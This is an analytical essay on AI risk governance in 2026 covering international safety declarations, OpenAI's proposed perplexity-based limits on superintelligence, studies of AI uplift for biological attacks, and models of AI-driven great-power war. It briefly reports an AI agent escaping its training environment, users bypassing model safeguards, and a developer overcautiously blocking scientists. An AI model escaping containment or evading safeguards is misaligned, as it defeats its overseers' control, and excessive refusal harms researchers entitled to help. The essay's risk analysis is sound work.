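On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

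The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, particularly for loss of control and for misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers promise to keep the ability to shut down models they control, to disclose known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promise to share information about serious incidents.

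This is useful work on biological attack, and outside evaluators may well find dangers that a company has missed. But the declaration sets no common limit on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The declaration also does not address wars between states or governments using AI against their own citizens. The promise to share warnings would help less in a crisis between the United States and China, since neither country has made that promise.

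Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a broader framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also called for stronger institutions to deal with AI risks, especially in poorer countries, and for shared regional pools of computing power.

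Guterres addressed war the next day, telling the Security Council that AI was already helping to select targets and that integrating it with nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and insists that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons.

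Guterres's timetable is fast for diplomacy but slow compared with Amodei's forecast for AI. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or between early 2027 and early 2028. Even if every country kept to Guterres's schedule, the framework would not be ready until November 2027, and states would then have to put it into practice. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, as The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes, so somebody else will have to press for it.

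In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump gathered top executives in September 2026, and they signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. An AI company may therefore assume that governments are handling the danger when the government with the most influence over it has largely left that task to the companies.

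### Limits on how capable AI may become

Some of the companies have started to propose rules for themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

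The post also weakens the argument for waiting. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman conceding that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. In 2025 Altman planned to solve alignment and then distribute superintelligence widely, but he now thinks alignment might not be enough even to keep people in control.

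OpenAI suggests using a measure called perplexity to decide when a model has reached a limit. A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be set as a minimum allowed perplexity.

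Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict an enormous body of text, and that the methods developers apply afterwards mainly put that intelligence to use. Companies could therefore use one scale to compare models with very different uses.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, since he thinks developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But he warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as coding and gets rewarded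 for success, so a cap could push developers to do more of that instead.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap left developers no other way to improve. The extra year would still be valuable to anyone trying to negotiate a treaty.

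Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the post, calls it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This is too dismissive. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that has lost ground by pausing has an obvious interest in making its rivals pause too. But the limits do not bind anyone until somebody sets a number and appoints an inspector.

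Even working limits would only partly address misuse. They are based on a model's general ability, and an attacker may not need a model close to the limit. The safeguards could include defenses against misuse, and OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That monitoring might also help a company notice a customer building a weapon, but it would not help with a stolen copy of the model. Limits would also do little to prevent a coup, because robots that replace a dictator's police need to be obedient but not especially intelligent.

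Limits might do more to prevent war, though Altman and Brockman's proposal isn't designed for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a leading power will attack a rival that is about to overtake it, or that the rival will attack before it falls hopelessly behind. If the United States and China both accepted a limit and could inspect each other's data centers, each would have less to fear. But the proposal is addressed to developers, so an army that trains its own models would not be a party to it. And if only American companies slowed down, the balance between the two countries could shift in a way that makes war more likely.

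### If the change takes decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would say that much of this hurry is misplaced. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions will have time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from making useful products, and both from the much slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades after they could buy them, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Medicine changes even more slowly, for good reason. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor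 expect such experiences to keep AI from taking over dangerous tasks quickly, however fast the models improve.

They also prefer building resilience over restricting AI. A rule that lets only a few companies have powerful AI concentrates power, and a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since an email written to deceive someone may look like ordinary marketing. They would put the main defenses outside the model, for example in filters that catch fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

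This argument is persuasive about institutions, and it makes the fourth breakdown seem less urgent, because a weak health ministry would have decades to improve before it had to handle many new treatments. The argument is weaker for biological attacks. A hospital has to test a program, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, but an attacker can skip all three. Email filters also improve by learning from millions of small frauds, whereas learning about engineered pathogens from repeated attacks would be too dangerous.

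Like the abundance essays, Narayanan and Kapoor leave out war, though they do so explicitly. They exclude military AI because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. This removes from their analysis the institutions with the strongest reasons to adopt AI quickly. Guterres told the Security Council that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI targeting.

This argument also conflicts with the abundance essays' own predictions. If institutions have decades to prepare because AI spreads slowly, then the cures and the 20% growth will take decades too, and Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years is wrong. A defender of the essays would need the benefits to spread fast while the dangers spread slowly. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe suggest the reverse, because trials, regulators and untrained staff delay a malaria vaccine much more than they delay someone who wants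 to release a disease.

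## Biological attacks carried out with AI help

Making a dangerous virus requires much of the same knowledge as protecting people from it. A Google DeepMind researcher warned that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a bioweapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

Amodei expects AI to speed up medicine by ending a shortage of talent, but that shortage has also protected the public. Few people know how to produce a virus, and most of them have careers to lose and no wish to hurt anyone. If AI gives everybody that skill, the few who want to cause harm will have it too. For this reason, Amodei warned in 2026 of an attack with casualties in the millions.

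Developers can't easily build AI that helps scientists interpret experiments without also helping people who want to cause harm. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw results from experiments on biological samples. OpenAI wants agents that can make sense of failed experiments and ambiguous images because scientists deal with these every day while developing new treatments. The same skill could help a beginner with a harmful project who has no colleague to ask about failed experiments.

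Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. Even a modest amount of uplift might matter.

### Why ordinary policing might not be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion using only glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could have threatened terrible punishments for building one, and almost everyone would have obeyed.

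Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy a civilization even at great cost to themselves. If only one person in a million belongs to this group, the world has about 8,000 of them. Police usually catch murderers after the murder, and the threat of being caught deters most other would-be murderers. Arrest and deterrence don't help much against someone who is willing to die and needs to succeed only once.

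Disease makes an attack more dangerous because it spreads by itself. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year, a small nuclear bomb and a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the weapon were the bomb, but civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years if it were the pathogen, because only one team would need to succeed.

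Bostrom's general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop crimes in advance, no one can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

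The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme cases make a poor basis for policy.

Hanson's demand for data is fair, and researchers have begun to collect some on biology. The abundance visions are also more fragile than civilization itself. An attack could spoil a decade of medical progress while killing far fewer than 15 percent of humanity, which is about 1.2 billion people.

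### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the test in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

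The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an effect).

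AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work after the first practice task into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

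Too few people succeeded for the trial to establish whether the chatbots helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not give beginners a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they were no help.

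The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But an attacker could spend a year on the project, study at night and pay someone for advice, none of which the trial allowed.

### Bad hands or bad advice

Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks. This suggested that the obstacle was tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots would make little difference.

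In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) doubt this. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, and the research institute RAND, they reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks, looking at the choice of which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. Participants had to make this choice before they touched any equipment, and a model can work it out on a computer.

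The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right pieces, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones. Their notebooks recorded which pieces they then used. In their last attempts, 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did, a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part. The original count would have implied 21%.

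Models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice and handled poorly written questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. They expect a new trial could show more uplift.

The 41% is a best case, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the manual work. Even with correct advice, a person still has considerable work to do to produce a virus. The 5.2% success rate comes from a trial of models that the leading companies have since replaced several times, and only repeating the trial with current models would show how far the rate has changed.

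### Questions on a screen and plans on paper

Studies done on a computer are cheaper and quicker, and their results are more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight tests. Some could consult several AI models, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

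AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. On a test about human pathogens, the beginners scored 41% and the experts 31%. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of the AI users reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

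AI made no clear difference on one virology task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, which was in finding the right information. An attacker would not be given that paper, so AI could help an attacker more than this exception suggests.

Amazon tried a third design, in which people write a plan but don't carry it out. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to play attackers with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, large enough to matter, and present both when AI helped to write a plan and when it helped to improve one. By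 this standard, they found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Biological weapons showed the least uplift. On average, the experts gave AI-assisted biological plans a less than 3% chance of causing mass casualties.

That result concerns one company's model before release. It also depends on experts guessing whether a plan would work, and experts guess badly on this subject. Before the Active Site results came out, virologists expected 40% of the AI group to finish.

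The newest models are far more knowledgeable than the ones in the 2025 trial. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses OpenAI's latest flagship model, released in November 2026. With the biological filters off, the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology problems on which experts average 21.6%. That was only about three percentage points better than the previous version, and it did worse than that version on two other tests. SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability. The score measures the model's knowledge and leaves out any questions it refused, so an ordinary user with the filters on would get less help.

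Scores on computer-based tests can rise by 40 points without anyone having learned to keep cells alive. A laboratory trial is a closer measure of what people can do, but it is slow. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial writes for the evaluation group METR that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies launched four leading models. This organizer recommends running a trial every six months to check the results of quicker tests.

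### Whether experts are the greater danger

All of these studies tested beginners, and a skeptic could say that they tested the wrong people. A biologist with a doctorate already has the practical skills and access to a laboratory, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that AI can supply.

The 2001 anthrax attacks give this some support. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines.

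Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used it in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, all of these users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them meant harm. In one case, from May, the user asked for help with a grant application.

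A little arithmetic shows why neither group can be ignored. The number of successful attacks to expect is

attacks = *N* × *m* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people in a group, *m* the share who want to attack, and *s* the share of those who would succeed. Suppose that one person in a million wants to attack. Among 100 million beginners that makes 100 people, and if AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Among 500,000 trained biologists there is on average half a person, and if AI raises the chance from 20% to 40%, the expected number again rises from 0.1 to 0.2. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a tiny improvement for a very large group can add as much danger as a big improvement for a small one.

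In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) worry more about the many people in between. They distinguish routine laboratory skills, which a person can learn in weeks, from the judgment to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years to develop. In their view, the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the routine skills, and American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone.

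The Active Site trial partly supports Jia and colleagues, who might be expected to stress the danger because they work at SecureBio, which exists to prevent such attacks. More than half of the beginners learned to grow cells without AI. Far fewer completed the later tasks, and at least some of those failures came from choosing the wrong materials, a mistake that a better model can correct.

There is less evidence on experts. In a test of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for a biological catastrophe with AI than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. The METR post calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now, but warns that they will be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define.

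### What the forecasters expect

Turning such results into a risk estimate requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, and there is too little history to base that on. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good records for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

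The forecasters' median answer was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had made no significant difference in the Active Site trial. They would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold increase in the success rate would only roughly double their original estimate, because a beginner who can do the laboratory work still has to obtain materials, escape notice and want to kill people.

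An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was more pessimistic. The median expert thought the yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched the best team of experts on a virology test. Most participants did not expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The later forecasters still put the risk at 0.3%, probably partly because the test turned out to mean less than the experts had supposed and partly because people are slow to act on their own predictions.

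GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how many more deaths AI-assisted attacks could cause. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

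An AI enthusiast could reasonably welcome that figure. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a technology that ended malaria and added 12,000 deaths from terrorism would prevent far more deaths than it added.

On average, the benefits outweigh the risk, but the estimate covers only lone attackers, and the deaths would come in a single epidemic rather than being spread evenly over the years. A risk of 1.0% a year comes to nearly 10% over the decade in which Amodei expects his cures, and the epidemic would arrive while those cures were still in trials.

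### What an attack would do to the promised cures

The COVID-19 pandemic, whatever its origin, is a measured example of such a loss. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, to 71.4 years, its 2012 level. Yet the pandemic killed about 0.2% of humanity, roughly one eightieth of the death toll Bostrom would count as devastation.

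People also died of treatable diseases. The WHO estimated that malaria killed 69,000 more people in 2020 than in 2019, and attributed about two thirds of the increase to disruptions in prevention, diagnosis and treatment. A new malaria vaccine would face similar disruptions. Hospitals would suspend its trials to make room for the sick, factories would switch to the emergency vaccine, and donor governments would spend their money at home.

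Life expectancy recovered within a few years of COVID-19. Another pandemic on that scale would delay the cures Amodei predicts but probably not prevent them. It might even speed some up, as COVID-19 did for mRNA vaccines. An attack could still be worse than a natural outbreak of the same size, because an attacker who escapes can try again and others can copy the method.

### Research after an attack

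A deliberate attack would also change how governments regulate biology. After the anthrax letters, the United States tightened its rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens and began checking the backgrounds of those who do. An attack that killed a million people would surely bring much stricter rules.

Some of the likely restrictions have already been proposed. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, licenses for amateur biologists, and leaving the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored companies. Proposals from Harvard's Belfer Center would require a federal license for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before each purchase and a record of every later transfer.

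These are sensible precautions, and adopting them before an attack would make one less likely. But they would slow the research that the abundance visions depend on. Amodei's tenfold speedup needs millions of AI systems directing experiments in many laboratories. After an attack, a frightened government might forbid AI to direct any experiment with a virus. Doctors use modified viruses in gene therapy and some cancer treatments, so such a ban would make cancer patients wait longer for new treatments.

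Scientists are already losing some of the help they get from AI. Anthropic has added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also serve weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains that work on a new vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon, and that the company chose to be overly cautious in its five cases. Some of the people it stopped may therefore have been looking for a cure.

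### Whether defense can keep up

The best reason to worry less is that AI also helps defenders, who far outnumber attackers, have more money and don't need to hide. They could use AI to design vaccines, spot outbreaks early and catch suspicious orders for DNA. But an AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, while most defenses take years to build or months to manufacture.

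Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week of those eleven months. AI might save more time by predicting which vaccines will work, and governments have backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But if infections doubled every week and nothing slowed the spread, 100 infections would become about two million in that time. Poor countries would wait even longer for protection if their governments could not deliver the doses.

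If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means facing a quarter as many of them. AI can help identify an unfamiliar pathogen in sewage or hospital samples, but somebody must already be collecting those samples in enough cities to catch the first cases.

Cleaner air would help against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps already exist, but electricians would need years to install them in the schools, offices and trains of even one country. AI can do little to speed up the installation until robots can do the work.

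Screening orders for synthetic DNA is quicker, because a supplier can update its software in a day. It can also stop an attack before it starts. The Belfer Center wants screening to cover every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. AI also helps people evade screening. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of this ability.

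The quickest defense is in the AI model itself, which can be corrected within a week, faster than any vaccine factory can respond. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate filters off, refused only about 2% of requests for help in evading DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

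Experts think that combining AI safeguards with DNA screening could work. Assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, which would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

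Companies protect their models largely by choice. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic stopped its five cases voluntarily and that no law required it to. The experts also assumed in their estimate that the most capable models stay on their developers' computers. Anyone who can download a model can remove its refusals, and defense then depends on DNA suppliers, air filters and stockpiles of masks, which take longer to put in place.

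## War between great powers

Unlike bioterrorism, which requires someone who wants to kill people, a war between great powers can begin even when both governments would prefer peace. The promise of enormous wealth from AI could make such a war more likely.

War wastes lives and property, so some deal would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80% of what was in dispute, both would avoid the war's losses. Governments still go to war, so something must keep them from making these deals.

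In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why governments go to war: they hide how strong they are, and they cannot bind themselves to keep their promises.

Hidden strength helps explain why Russia and Japan fought in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct this mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan. AI makes strength easier to hide, because a satellite can photograph a data center but can't show how capable the AI inside is.

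A country that is losing ground to a rival can make a deal with it today, but nobody can force the rival to honor the deal after it has grown stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the declining country attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

German leaders had this fear in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and threaten the survival of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Any Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

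### A two-period example

A small example shows when a declining country would choose war. There is one unit of wealth today and *V* units tomorrow, and two countries have to divide both. The declining country would win a war today with probability *p*, but tomorrow its chance falls to *q*. The winner takes everything, and war destroys a fraction *c* of the wealth. By fighting today, the declining country can expect

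*p*(1 − *c*)(1 + *V*)

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer today is the whole of today's wealth, which is 1. Tomorrow the rival will be stronger and will offer only what the declining country could expect from fighting then, *q*(1 − *c*)*V*. The declining country therefore fights today if

*p*(1 − *c*)(1 + *V*) > 1 + *q*(1 − *c*)*V*

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.2, except where the table changes them.

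| Case | Fight today | Keep the peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1 | 0.8 | 1.16 | Peace |
| *V* = 10 | 4.4 | 2.6 | War |
| *V* = 10, and war destroys 80% of the wealth | 1.1 | 1.4 | Peace |
| *V* = 10, with 40% of tomorrow's wealth guaranteed | 4.4 | 5.0 | Peace |

War becomes the better choice once *V* passes 2.5. At the 20% annual growth in Amodei's dream scenario, an economy reaches 2.5 times its original size in about five years.

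When *V* is 10, fighting leaves both countries worse off. Each has an even chance of winning the 8.8 units that survive, so each can expect 4.4. If the declining country were guaranteed 40% of tomorrow's wealth, it would get 5 and its rival 6. Both would prefer this deal, but they have no way to enforce it.

The numbers are invented, and the assumptions are strong: each country acts as one person, knows the odds, values tomorrow as much as today and cares only about the average result, and the rising country sets the terms tomorrow.

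The result depends heavily on which country sets the terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) lets the declining country make the offers. Tomorrow it has to give its rival only what the rival could win by fighting, 0.64*V*, and it keeps the other 0.36*V*. At *V* = 10, peace is now worth 4.6 to the declining country, slightly more than war, and it prefers war only when *V* exceeds 15.

In this version, more wealth can cause a war only if power also shifts far enough. For very patient states, Powell derives the condition (*p* − *q*)(1 − *c*) > *c*. If war destroys a fifth of the wealth, the declining country's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points for war to be worthwhile. The danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, and an AI that speeds up weapons research might cause one. If the two countries stay equally matched (*p* = *q*), war isn't worthwhile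 in either version, however much wealth grows.

### Whether a bigger pie buys peace

An optimist could reply that abundance makes war pointless because there will be enough for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies fight less, and they think an intelligence explosion could let everyone live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. A government that could have this seems to have little reason to risk a nuclear war.

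In the example, however, a bigger pie turns peace into war, because the declining country has more to lose from being weak when the two sides divide the pie.

The example treats ten units of wealth as ten times as good as one, but the optimist could fairly object that people who are already rich gain less from more money. If the value of wealth in each period instead grows with its square root, ten units are worth only 3.2 times as much as one. War is then the better choice when *V* exceeds about 4.2, instead of 2.5, so the two countries would still fight at *V* = 10.

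But the declining country now needs a guarantee of only about 7.5% of future wealth to keep the peace, down from 34% before this change. A very rich winner could easily afford that, so the optimist is right that both sides could live very well.

A promise to share the abundance from AI would still need a guarantee. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* accepts that shared abundance would be far more attractive than the risk of nuclear war if the promise were credible. But it argues that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others. No outside pressure could then make that country keep its promise.

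Countries have sometimes solved this problem by sharing power, which is harder to take back than a promise. Fearon gives the example of "compensation" in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack it. The equivalent with AI would be to share chips, or to leave the rival in control of something the winner needs. For example, China refines most of the world's rare earths, which gives it some leverage over foreign manufacturers, though a superintelligence might find substitutes.

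Sharing power creates its own commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a destructive war. Chips pose a similar problem because a country that receives them to cure diseases can also use them to design weapons.

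The post suggests an AI that would refuse to help its own government overpower other countries. Such an AI could make a government's promise not to do so credible if rivals could inspect the AI's training and be sure that nobody would retrain it. Inspection would require the government to give foreigners access to its most valuable military secret, which would be hard for even a friendly government to accept.

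### The entente strategy

Under Amodei's entente strategy, as quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that support its effort to promote democracy. As more countries join, Amodei expects the remaining adversaries to conclude that giving up the contest is better than fighting a superior enemy.

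A rival might prefer to fight before its enemy becomes superior. In the example, the coalition's lead lowers *q*, which gives the rival a reason to attack now. The offer to share would remove this reason if the rival believed it.

Amodei has made clear what his coalition's lead in AI would mean for its rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read both essays could reasonably conclude that the peace that followed would be bad for China.

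In his policy essay, Amodei wants the coalition's members to share chips freely, defend one another and coordinate drug approvals, while each government keeps full authority over its own affairs. Countries less like the founders could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

One of those standards is that members reject AI-powered repression. Most Chinese people would gain if China met it, but a leader who relies on surveillance might lose office. Powell shows that a ruling group may choose war over a deal that is better for the country if winning would improve its own chance of staying in power. Offering China a share of AI's benefits might therefore do little to persuade the people who decide whether China fights.

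Amodei has serious reasons for wanting the lead anyway. He expects dictators to use AI-controlled drones, which he thinks only a comparably powerful AI could counter. He also fears that whoever is ahead may pull further away, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and he doesn't want the leader to be the Chinese Communist Party. Even a balance of power worries him, since it could leave the world divided among dictatorships that nobody could overthrow.

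If the democracies held back and China kept going, the danger of war would remain, because the democracies would be the declining side and would have the reason to strike first. The two-period example favors keeping the countries roughly equal, but Amodei's point about AI building better AI suggests that equality might not last.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark expects the entente strategy to make China race too, leading both sides to cut corners on safety and build AI that nobody can control. He calls this a "suicide race" because both countries lose massively if either one finishes.

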